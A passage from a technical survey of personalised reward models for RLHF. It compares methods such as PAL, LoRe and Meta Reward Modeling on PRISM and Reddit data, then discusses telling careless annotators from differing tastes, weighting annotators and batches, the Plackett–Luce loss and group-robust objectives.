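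Larger language models can take a person's comparisons as text input, but may not learn the person's preferences from them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such models and then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in each person's history, so that it showed the opposite preferences. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Yet the models had used the histories in training. For one model on data with two types of user, including the history raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions in the history.

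Their alternative writes each comparison into a small matrix W of person-specific weights:

W ← W + η · v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a learned direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. In a simplified one-block analysis, reversing every label exactly reverses the change in the reward. In the experiments, reversing the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. The effect on a new response is again a sum of votes from similar comparisons, so the bias that Sun and colleagues found could arise here too.

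*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write out its reasoning as it scores responses. The model uses a person's history to draft a description of the person and a list of weighted criteria for the current request, then scores the responses against them. It first learns to imitate examples that another model wrote, and then reinforcement learning rewards correct predictions and criteria that match what users said they wanted. To reduce noise, the system can draft several sets of criteria and average the scores, and it can include scores based on the histories of similar users.

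### Seven methods on the same data

Cai and colleagues give the most direct comparison of these methods. They randomly split the people in PRISM and in the Reddit data into two equal groups, trained on one group and adapted to the other, and repeated this with 20 different splits. They tested on half of each person's comparisons. On PRISM, the methods could use all the remaining comparisons, while on the Reddit data they used 100 or 150 from each person in the training group and 50 from each new person. Most methods started from the embeddings of the same pretrained reward model, Skywork V1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over everyone in both groups.

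| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs each | Reddit, 150 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork V2, no further training | 60.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Pooled loss | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| GPO (a transformer that reads earlier comparisons) | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
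| SynthesizeMe (a written persona), fine-tuned | 64.4 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V2 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

PAL's 64.5% is probably a misprint, since it scored 65.8% for people in training and 65.9% for new people.

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from learning what the annotators have in common. On PRISM, the pooled loss adds 4.9 percentage points to Skywork V1. Meta Reward Modeling adds another 0.5 on the same base model, and switching to Skywork V2 adds a further 0.4. On the Reddit data with 100 pairs, the corresponding gains are 5.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. The comparison doesn't include a pooled model on Skywork V2, so it is unclear how much of the best method's lead would remain if it did. Cai and colleagues mark only the Skywork V2 version of Meta Reward Modeling as significantly better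 than the best competing method.

Their other experiments suggest that little of the gain on PRISM comes from differences in taste. Fitting each person's weights without the shared starting point lowered accuracy for new people from 64.9% to 63.1%, more than a point below the pooled model. Using two reward functions instead of one helped only slightly, and more than two made no noticeable difference. With a single function, each person's weight only rescales the same scores, so everyone gets the same ranking of responses unless a weight is negative.

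LoRe did far better when Bose and colleagues, who created it, tested it themselves. It scored 71.0% on PRISM, against 62.5% for the pooled model, also with Skywork embeddings and 20 random splits. That is eight points above Cai and colleagues' result for LoRe, a larger gap than between any two trained methods in their later comparison. Differences in training cannot fully explain this, because the untrained Skywork model, which should behave identically in both papers, scored 56.8% on the Reddit data in the LoRe paper and 62.6% in the later one. The test data or their processing must therefore have differed.

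### Larger gains on simulated tastes

PAL's strongest results come from a version of the Reddit data in which simulated annotators care about length. The majority prefer longer summaries and the minority shorter ones. PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for annotators in the training data and 91.6% for new annotators, after ten comparisons from each. Ordinary DPO reached 58.9% and 55.4%. Another test used tinted images, with one group preferring red tones and another blue. PAL reached 95.2% on this test and a pooled model 75.4%.

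On real choices between images, a PAL model with a single prototype, which treats everyone alike, already beat the previous best method. In the PAL paper, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict instructions researchers give annotators about what to value, which remove much of the disagreement that a personalised model could learn.

The choice of test pairs can also determine how useful personalisation appears. PersonalLLM is a dataset whose simulated users each weight ten existing reward models differently. Bose and colleagues paired the response that each simulated user scored highest with the one that user scored lowest. On the most diverse group of users, the pooled model predicted 86.4% of these choices and LoRe predicted 93.8%. These users suited LoRe because their rewards were weighted sums of reward functions, as LoRe assumes. In Wang and colleagues' version of the same dataset,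 the pooled model scored about 49%, as expected if users split evenly over the test pairs. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results in per cent for the smaller of two base models. The other two datasets in the table have two and four types of simulated user, like those in Kim and Kim's tests.

| Method | Two types | Four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
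| Comparisons as text in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Person-specific matrix (Wang and colleagues) | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Meta Reward Modeling gained half a point on PRISM, but almost 20 points when two types of user wanted opposite things. Results also varied between laboratories. Kim and Kim's remedy for posterior collapse scored about 59% with four types of user in another laboratory's tests, roughly three points lower than in their own tests on larger models.

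In the P-GenRM paper, Zhang and colleagues used real users, but only those who remained after filtering. This filtering reduced the Arena data to 131 people, and they filtered PRISM in a similar way. All models in the table have eight billion parameters, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Arena, filtered | PRISM, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no information about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
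| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Pooled loss | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 sets of criteria | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The pooled model, trained on the unfiltered data, again beat PAL and variational preference learning, this time by five to ten points. P-GenRM did better still, but it reasons before it scores and the pooled model does not, so the comparison does not isolate the value of knowing the user. The standard errors on the Arena data are close to two points. Of the 24 sets of criteria, 16 came from the user's own history and eight from similar users. Using only eight sets from similar users lowered accuracy on PRISM to 57.7%, so other people's tastes were a poor substitute for the user's own.

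Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had a language model write one response that met a user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the response that met the criteria in 72–76% of cases, depending on the subject. It could do this because the responses also differed in general quality. Human raters scored the helpfulness of the responses that met the criteria at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, and the others at 4.3 to 4.6. PAL performed at chance level, while GPO and variational preference learning scored between 58% and 68%. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several.

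They also tested whether the benchmark predicts which reward models most improve a language model's answers. Over six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it guided reinforcement learning. Both correlations were higher than those for the filtered Arena and PRISM data, but with six models a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

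### Ceilings, new people and the worst-served

No reward model can predict every answer, because people are inconsistent. In the running example, a model that always predicts B is right 52.6% of the time. A model given one earlier answer from each person can reach 69.8%, and one given everybody's exact utilities can reach only 79.8%. Without repeated comparisons by the same annotators, we can't tell how far 65% accuracy on PRISM is from the highest possible.

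Testing a method only on new comparisons by people in its training data can miss a failure to adapt to other people. In Bose and colleagues' experiment on PRISM, PAL scored 70.8% for people in the training data and LoRe scored 71.0%. For new people, PAL scored 59.0%, while LoRe stayed at 71.0%. On the simulated length preferences, a personalised version of DPO scored 91% for people in the training data and 55% for new people. But in Cai and colleagues' comparison, each method's scores for the two groups differed by at most about half a point.

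Repeating an experiment over 20 splits does not show how the result would change with other annotators. The overall Reddit score covers the same 40 people in every split, and for the best method it varied by 0.3 points. The average score for the 20 people in training, who changed from split to split, varied by about one point. If that variation comes from differences between people, the average for a new sample of 40 annotators would also vary by about one point. The difference between two methods varies less, because both are tested on the same people.

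Accuracy for one person is much less certain, with a standard error of 24 points if the person has four test answers and the true accuracy is 65%. Cai and colleagues nevertheless rank people by measured accuracy and report averages for the lowest. For new people on PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling scored 37.9% for the worst 10%, 43.9% for the worst 20% and 53.2% for the worst 50%. The first two scores are below chance. Cai and colleagues take such scores as a sign that some people's preferences are hard to learn.

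Chance alone could produce almost the same figures. If the model predicted everyone's choices with 64.9% accuracy and each person had ten test answers, the averages would be about 37%, 44% and 53%. The paper does not give the number of test answers per person, and if there were more than ten, some real differences between people would be needed to explain the scores. The same problem affects the groups of similar users in the P-GenRM paper. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% between groups, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, but half of the groups had 105 or fewer test comparisons, and a group of 105 has a standard error of 4.6 points. Researchers could check whether a method really fails some people by using half of each person's test answers to identify the worst-served people and the other half to score them.

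## Telling careless answers from different tastes

Fitting personal rewards assumes that annotators disagree only because their tastes differ, but some people click without reading. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Developers see only the choices, so they have to infer which kind of disagreement they have. If they guess wrong, they either fit rewards to random clicks or discard the views of people who want something unusual.

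### A temperature per person or a reward per person

Suppose everyone shares one utility and people differ only in how reliably they follow it. Each annotator i then needs an inverse temperature βᵢ, and the loss is

L = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( βᵢ · ( r(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ) − r(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ) ) ).

If people are equally reliable but want different things, each needs a separate reward, as in the model that Sun and colleagues use:

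L = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( rᵢ(xᵢⱼ, y⁺ᵢⱼ) − rᵢ(xᵢⱼ, y⁻ᵢⱼ) ).

In the reliability loss, βᵢ multiplies the effect of each of annotator i's answers on the scores. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random and has no influence. One with a negative β tends to pick the worse response, so each choice lowers the score of the chosen response.

The reliability loss is the special case of the personal loss in which rᵢ = βᵢ · r. Everyone's utility gaps must then be in the same proportions, but this restricts nothing when there is only one pair. We therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart from answers about a single pair, however many we collect. In the running example, a shared reward that puts A one unit below B, with β = 1 for the majority and β = −3 for the minority, reproduces every choice probability exactly.

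### Fixing the scale and the sign

As in the basic Bradley–Terry model, doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a β of 0.5 has no meaning until developers fix the scale. For example, they can set one person's β to 1 or fix the spread of the rewards.

Reversing the sign of every β and every reward also leaves the fit unchanged. A reward that puts A three units above B, with β = 1 for the minority and β = −1/3 for the majority, fits the running example equally well. One of the two groups is always treated as adversarial, and which one depends on where training starts. If everyone starts with the same positive β, the first reward favors B, which wins 52.6% of the overall vote. Once people have answered often enough, later updates give the minority a negative β, and their choices of A then count as evidence for B.

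A low β can mean mild preferences rather than carelessness. Someone with mild preferences gives the same answers as someone with strong preferences who often misclicks, and this ambiguity matters when a developer averages utilities over people.

### Three annotators

An annotator's answers about different kinds of pairs can help distinguish carelessness from different tastes. Suppose each annotator judges 20 pairs in which one response contains a factual error, and 20 in which one response is shorter but otherwise just as good. A typical annotator values the correct response in the first kind of pair, and the shorter response in the second, two units more than the alternative. A dissenter agrees about errors but values the longer response two units more. A third annotator clicks at random. Most people in the dataset resemble the typical annotator, so the shared reward matches that annotator's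 utilities.

| | Picks the correct response | Picks the shorter response | Agrees with the shared reward overall | Same answer when asked twice | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 88% | 88% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| Dissenter | 88% | 12% | 50% | 79% | 0 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The dissenter and the random clicker both agree with the shared reward half the time, so both get β = 0. The reliability loss then gives no weight to any of the dissenter's answers, even those about errors, where the dissenter is as reliable as the typical annotator.

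Sorting the answers by kind of pair helps distinguish careless answers from different tastes. Based on the average log-likelihood, the dissenter's 40 answers are about 500,000 times as probable under the dissenter's own utilities as under β = 0. With only two answers of each kind, the ratio is 3.7, so a website visitor who votes a few times can't be classified with any confidence.

Repeated comparisons separate careless answers from different tastes, even if no one knows that annotators disagree about length. But an annotator who is indifferent to length will also answer inconsistently on pairs that differ in length, and only pairs in which one response contains an error distinguish that annotator from one who clicks at random.

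An annotator who disagreed with the typical one about everything would get β = −1. Taste is a poor explanation for someone choosing the erroneous response 88% of the time, and it is more likely that they misread the instructions. If the same person had judged only pairs that differ in length, taste would be the natural explanation.

A single β also cannot describe someone who knows a lot about cooking but guesses about tax law, because β stays the same in every context. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes this limitation.

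Carelessness can take different forms. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes one annotator who is either fully committed or answering at random, and another who has a low inverse temperature, β. An annotator who is committed half the time and one with β = 0.5 both pick the better response 56% of the time when it is better by half a unit. When it is better by four units, the first picks it 74% of the time and the second 88%. Pairs with an obvious answer are therefore the best place to look for lapses of attention.

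### Learning rewards and reliability together

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the reliability loss with a version of expectation–maximisation. In each round, the algorithm replaces the logistic likelihood with a quadratic function, which makes the updates easy to solve. With the rewards held fixed, a worker's inverse temperature becomes

β = ½ Σⱼ dⱼ / ( Σⱼ κⱼ dⱼ² + 1 ),

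where dⱼ is the current reward of the item the worker chose minus that of the item the worker rejected. The factor κⱼ, which is at most ¼, comes from the previous round. The 1 comes from a prior that pulls workers with few answers towards β = 0. The algorithm then solves for the rewards with every β fixed. It shifts the rewards to average zero, scales them to a root-mean-square of 1 and adjusts each β to compensate. Every worker starts at β = 0.8.

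The numerator is positive if a worker's choices mostly agree with the current rewards. A worker whose only choice was the item one unit worse gets a β of about −0.4, so the next update treats that choice as weak evidence for the item the worker rejected.

The method was tested on two datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two photographed people was older, making 250,249 comparisons in all. In the other dataset, 624 workers compared reading passages by difficulty, making 11,763 comparisons. The method ordered 79.21% of the pairs of faces correctly, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% correctly. On the passages, the method scored 69.59% and Bradley–Terry 68.04%, but CrowdBT, an older reliability method, did best with 70.02%. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions.

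The advantage was clearer when the researchers added artificial spammers, who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. When spammers made up as much as 44.4% of workers, the new method and two similar ones consistently performed best, while the ordinary model got substantially worse. But in simulations without adversarial workers, the ordinary model did better when data were sparse, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

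Shejole and colleagues also prove that each update ends near its best possible solution, but the proof assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an ideal annotator picks the better item at most 55% of the time, and their program uses a much wider range.

A person's age is a fact, so a worker who consistently disagrees about it is wrong. These experiments support reliability weights for factual questions like this, but they don't test how the weights affect people with different tastes.

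### Estimating the attention of ordinary users

Companies can't easily put test questions to people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A user with attentiveness η picks the stronger model's response with probability

½ + η · (μ − ½),

where μ is the rate at which fully attentive users pick it. With μ = 0.9 and 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 45 times and a random clicker about 25 times. The method needs only these counts and never looks at the text. Expectation–maximisation estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and Bayes' rule then gives an estimate for each one.

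The counts alone can't separate attention (η) from taste (μ). A user picks the stronger model 60% of the time if η = 1 and μ = 0.6, but also if η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in most of their work that μ is known and the same for everyone. Under that assumption, an attentive user who finds the two models almost equally useful looks careless. If μ = 0.9, someone who picks the weaker model 60% of the time, perhaps because its answers are plainer, would get η = −0.25. The model doesn't allow negative values, so this user gets an η of zero, the same as someone who clicks at random.

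They suggest letting μ vary between groups of users who ask about different topics, or estimating it for each user with an existing reward model. Using a reward model could bring back the problem, because one trained on pooled data may misjudge what an unusual user would prefer.

The researchers simulated 400 users with 30 to 50 answers each. When attentive, a user picked the response that a particular reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose at random. The researchers kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and used DPO to train language models on those users' choices. In eight settings, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 8 percentage points.

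The gap between the two response-generating models mattered, as one set of win rates shows.

| Rate at which attentive users pick the stronger model | No filtering | Filtering by estimated attentiveness | Filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

All attentive users in these simulations had the same tastes, which came from the reward model that also scored the results. Filtering could not have removed attentive users with different tastes, because there were none.

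### Predicting reliability from personal traits

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) calculate each annotator's β as a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and religion, rather than estimating each β separately. To fix the scale, they set the weight of one trait to 1 and learn the others. The loss is convex in either the reward weights or the trait weights when the other set is fixed, but not in both together, so training alternates between gradient steps on each.

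They applied the method to the first turn of each PRISM dialogue, which gave 42,306 pairs from 1,500 annotators. The reward was a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers from a language model's embedding. Some of the estimated effects on β, each relative to a baseline group, were:

| Trait | Effect on β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
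| Lives in the United States | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Religion: other | −0.035 | −0.048 to −0.023 |
| Unsure whether they have used language models | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu and colleagues interpret higher values of β as greater rationality, but differences in taste would also explain them. If Americans' preferences are closer to the shared reward than other people's, Americans will get a higher β even if everyone answers with equal care. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the theory treats all pairs as independent even though each annotator supplied about 28 of them.

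The work mainly aims to measure uncertainty in the reward. For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the researchers could not tell which was better. They then chose the best of up to 128 answers using the lower end of each answer's interval instead of its estimated score. A separate reward model rated these cautious choices higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Both methods used the same fitted reward, so the result supports caution about uncertain scores but provides little evidence about whether modelling rationality helped.

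### When to give someone less weight

All three methods treat annotators as unreliable when they disagree with a shared standard. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* explicitly assumes that every pair has a hidden true preference and that each annotator has some probability of reporting it correctly. The paper describes this preference as a statistical summary of diverse views, but annotators still lose influence when they disagree with it.

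It is better to reduce an annotator's weight for failures that taste can't easily explain, such as always choosing the same side, or picking responses with plain errors when the task is to judge accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators by how consistent their answers are over time, across different wordings and orders of the same question, and between related questions, then multiplying each annotator's loss by that score. In the three-annotator case, the dissenter would keep as much weight as the typical annotator. The proposal is less fair to people with weak preferences, who will contradict themselves even when they read carefully.

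Filters based on agreement have performed poorly on subjective questions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other checks. In one, 123 people had rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered 16 survey questions, and 40 were spammers. On the survey, no filter classified workers more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A filter that rewards agreement can rate a person as reliable for always giving the most common answer.

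Wrongly removing a minority can also do more damage than leaving random clickers in. If 20% of the answers in the running example were random, A's share would move from 47.4% to 47.9%. Random clicks spread evenly over the data pull every win rate towards one half but don't change the order of the responses, although the developer needs more data to see that order. Removing the 30% who prefer A would change the average utility gap from 0.2 in A's favour to 1 in B's. Unlike random clicks, deliberately reversed answers can change the order if there are enough of them.

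Developers can also model carelessness and taste together. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each group of annotators its own correct label for every item, and each annotator a probability of ignoring that label. In a simulation with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and five labels for each of 500 items, its estimates of annotator reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed one correct label for everyone. A reward model could do the same by using a separate reward for each group in the reliability loss. Developers need to know which group each annotator belongs to, though, and an annotator whose tastes differ from their group's would still look careless.

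## Weights, batches and stable training

Carelessness is one reason to reduce an annotator's weight, and answering far more often than everyone else may be another. The pooled loss has one term for each comparison, so someone who judges 500 pairs has 100 times as much influence as someone who judges five. To give people equal influence, a developer can average each person's terms and then add up the averages, as LoRe does. Cai and colleagues instead write each person's training loss as a sum, so annotators who make more comparisons have more influence.

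### One heavy annotator and a hundred light ones

Suppose 70 people from the majority in the running example and 30 from the minority each compare A and B five times. One more person compares them 500 times and so supplies half the data. The table gives A's expected share of the votes and, in brackets, A's score minus B's.

| Weighting | Heavy annotator prefers A | Heavy annotator prefers B |
|---|---|---|
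| Every comparison counts equally | 71.3% (+0.91) | 37.1% (−0.53) |
| Every person counts equally | 47.9% (−0.09) | 47.2% (−0.11) |

If every comparison counts equally, one person's taste decides the ranking.

Equal weights per person have a drawback, because they count a noisy average of five answers as much as a more precise average of 500. Suppose the 101 people are drawn at random from a population in which everyone picks A with probability 0.474. The standard error of A's share is then 1.6 percentage points if comparisons count equally and 2.2 points if people do. With equal weights per person, the 1,000 answers give only as much precision as about 510 equally weighted answers. If the 101 people instead come from the split population of the running example, the standard error is 15.8 points if comparisons count equally and 3.6 points if people do, so equal weights per person are far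 better.

The two weightings also measure different things if prolific annotators have unusual tastes. Weighting each person equally describes the average annotator, who on a public website may have voted once without reading. The choice does not always matter. In 44 cases that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* summarises by category, averaging over cases and averaging over annotators gave results less than one point apart.

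When several people judge the same pair, developers must also choose whether to train on one label per pair or one per annotator. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a majority vote as the standard choice and tests it against training on every annotator's label. A majority vote exaggerates small leads. If five random people from the running example each answer once, A wins the vote 45.1% of the time. Training on the winners then puts A 0.195 below B, while training on every label puts it 0.104 below.

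### Why six answers are worth about two

Two answers from one person reflect the same tastes, so they are not independent evidence about the population. In the running example, the probability of picking A has a variance of 0.098 across people, and a single answer has a variance of 0.474 × 0.526 = 0.249. The ratio of the first variance to the second, 0.39, is the correlation between two answers by the same person to the same comparison.

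With correlation ρ, n answers from each of N people determine the pooled win rate as precisely as

N·n / ( 1 + (n − 1)·ρ )

independent answers. For six repeats from each of 1,000 people, this gives 6,000 / 2.97, or about 2,020. However often the same 1,000 people answer, the figure can never exceed 2,540. Someone who wants only the win rate should therefore recruit new people, while repeats are useful for learning how people differ.

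The correlation ρ also determines the best weights. If prolific annotators have the same mix of tastes as everyone else, the variance is lowest when person i's average has a weight proportional to nᵢ / (1 + (nᵢ − 1)·ρ), where nᵢ is that person's number of answers. With ρ = 0.39, the annotator with 500 answers should count only 1.3 times as much as one with five. With ρ = 0, the ratio would be 100, as in the pooled loss.

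These figures apply to repeats of one comparison. Answers about different pairs are usually less correlated, and an annotator who judged many pairs may be the only one who judged some of them. Reducing that annotator's weight then loses information that nobody else supplied.

### Error bars and test sets

Treating the 6,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.64 points for A's share of 47.4%, but the true standard error is 1.11 points. This makes A's shortfall from 50% look like four standard errors when it is 2.3.

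A simple remedy is to resample whole annotators, with all their answers, and refit the model to each new sample. Another is to include the annotator in the statistical model. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, uses regressions with a random intercept for each participant to represent that person's general tendency. A random intercept does not capture a person's preference for different kinds of response on different prompts.

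Even a weak correlation between the errors in one person's answers matters when each person gives many answers. With about 28 answers per person, as in Liu, Lu and Sun's study of personal traits, a correlation of 0.1 would make the correct confidence intervals nearly twice as wide as those that assume independent errors.

The same problem arises when developers split data into training and test sets. If a person's answers to a repeated comparison appear in both sets, a model can score well by memorizing them, and that score doesn't measure its accuracy on new pairs. Developers who want to know how a model will perform on new people have to test it on annotators whose answers were all kept out of training.

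Pairs from one ranking also belong on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. If an annotator ranks four responses and five of the six resulting pairs go into training, those five determine the order of the sixth pair unless its two responses are neighbours in the ranking. Half of the pairs in a ranking of four are not neighbours, and in a ranking of nine, 28 of the 36 are not.

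### Rankings in InstructGPT's batches

Correlated pairs caused trouble during training in 2022, when OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers first shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch, with the loss

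L = − ( 2 / (K(K − 1)) ) Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where the sum runs over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a ranking of K responses. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy and loss on validation data improved greatly.

The researchers attribute the overfitting to repetition, since each response in a ranking of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs. After shuffling, a response from a ranking of nine can contribute to eight separate updates in one pass, as many as in eight passes over unrepeated data. These reward models already overfitted after one such pass. Keeping the ranking together combines the eight contributions into one update. It also saves computation, because the model scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair.

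Dividing by the number of pairs has a separate effect. Without it, a ranking of nine would have six times the weight of a ranking of four. Grouping and weighting changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one pass over the data quickly made validation loss worse. The researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters because training one with 175 billion was less stable, although the larger model could reach a lower validation loss.

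The InstructGPT team split its data by user ID, which separated the customers who wrote the prompts but not the labellers who judged the responses. To test the model on new labellers, the team divided its labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups in training. OpenAI had selected its labellers, about 40 people, partly for agreeing with its researchers, so a less uniform group might show a larger gap.

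The joint likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's answers. If those answers fall into different batches and the program treats each batch separately, it loses the link between them. Keeping each person's answers in one batch preserves the link, but a batch of the same size then includes fewer people and is less varied. Sixty-four answers about A and B from 64 people estimate the win rate with a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. With eight answers from each of eight people, the standard error is 12.1 points, so the updates are about twice as noisy. Larger batches reduce this noise without splitting anyone's answers.

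### The Plackett–Luce loss

Splitting a ranking into pairs ignores the fact that the pairs must be consistent. Suppose a reward model scores X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and −1. If the three comparisons were independent, 12.7% of the probability would go to circular outcomes such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which no ranking can contain. The Plackett–Luce loss avoids this by treating the ranking as successive choices of the best remaining response:

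L = − Σₖ log( exp r(yₖ) / Σⱼ exp r(yⱼ) ), with j running from k to K,

where y₁ is the response ranked first and y_K the one ranked last. For two responses, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The language models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both losses recover the true reward if that reward is a weighted sum of known features and people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. With enough data, the Plackett–Luce loss gives estimates with lower variance. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

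The proof assumes that everyone has the same reward. When tastes differ, the two losses can converge on different scores. Suppose half of people value three responses at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. People split evenly on every pair and all three average utilities are zero, so the pairwise loss correctly gives a three-way tie. The Plackett–Luce loss puts the response valued at 0 ahead by 0.24. People rank this response second 76.5% of the time and seldom rank it last, and a single set of Plackett–Luce scores can fit that pattern only by scoring it slightly above the others.

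Practical evidence does not favour either loss. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier performance guarantees did not improve with longer rankings and could get worse. They proved a guarantee that does improve, but found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice, according to Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*.

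Katkuri and colleagues compared the losses on simulated robot arms. The AI model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing its task, and the researchers trained reward models with each loss on the same number of rankings. The Plackett–Luce loss had the higher average success rate in three of the nine combinations of task and ranking length. Its largest lead was 26% against 7%, with a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after. With only five runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also used a single AI judge, so it is weak evidence about rankings from people who disagree.

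The loss can also rank comparisons instead of responses. *ResponseRank* orders a group of comparisons by a signal of preference strength, such as response time, and applies the Plackett–Luce loss to the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses. Every ranking ends with an extra item whose gap is zero, which trains the model to score each chosen response above the rejected one.

### Losses for badly served groups

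Equal weights per person still let a large group outweigh a small one. A group-robust loss instead minimises the highest average loss of any group:

L = max over groups g of L_g.

Training alternates between improving the model and shifting weight towards groups with high losses. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains that the method also adjusts for group size, so that small groups are not disadvantaged.

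*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to DPO and a related method. In simulations, robust training gave a much lower worst-group loss than ordinary training or importance weighting, which corrects only for unequal amounts of data. The advantage was clearest when the groups were uneven. *TPO* (2026) also protects against changes within each group, in both the prompts people write and the preferences they report.

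Minimizing the worst group's loss is different from estimating average utility. In the running example, giving the two groups equal weight puts A 0.45 above B, while the group-robust loss gives A and B the same score. Scoring either response higher would raise one group's loss above 0.693, the loss from predicting 50%. With a single pair and two groups that prefer opposite responses, the result is always a tie, regardless of the groups' sizes or the strength of their preferences.

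A high loss can also come from careless answers. Annotators who click at random have an average loss of at least 0.693 under any model, and exactly 0.693 only if the model scores both responses in every pair equally. If these annotators form a separate group, such equal scores also minimize the group-robust loss. One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model trained on that group alone could achieve. This helps only partly, because if the other group values one response in a pair two units more than the alternative, the combined model would still estimate a gap of only 0.86.

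### The Robust Personalization Objective

Meta Reward Modeling, the method that adapts shared starting weights to each person, emphasises individuals instead of predefined groups. After adapting to each person in a batch, it measures the loss Lᵢ on that person's remaining comparisons. Cai and colleagues' Robust Personalization Objective multiplies the loss by

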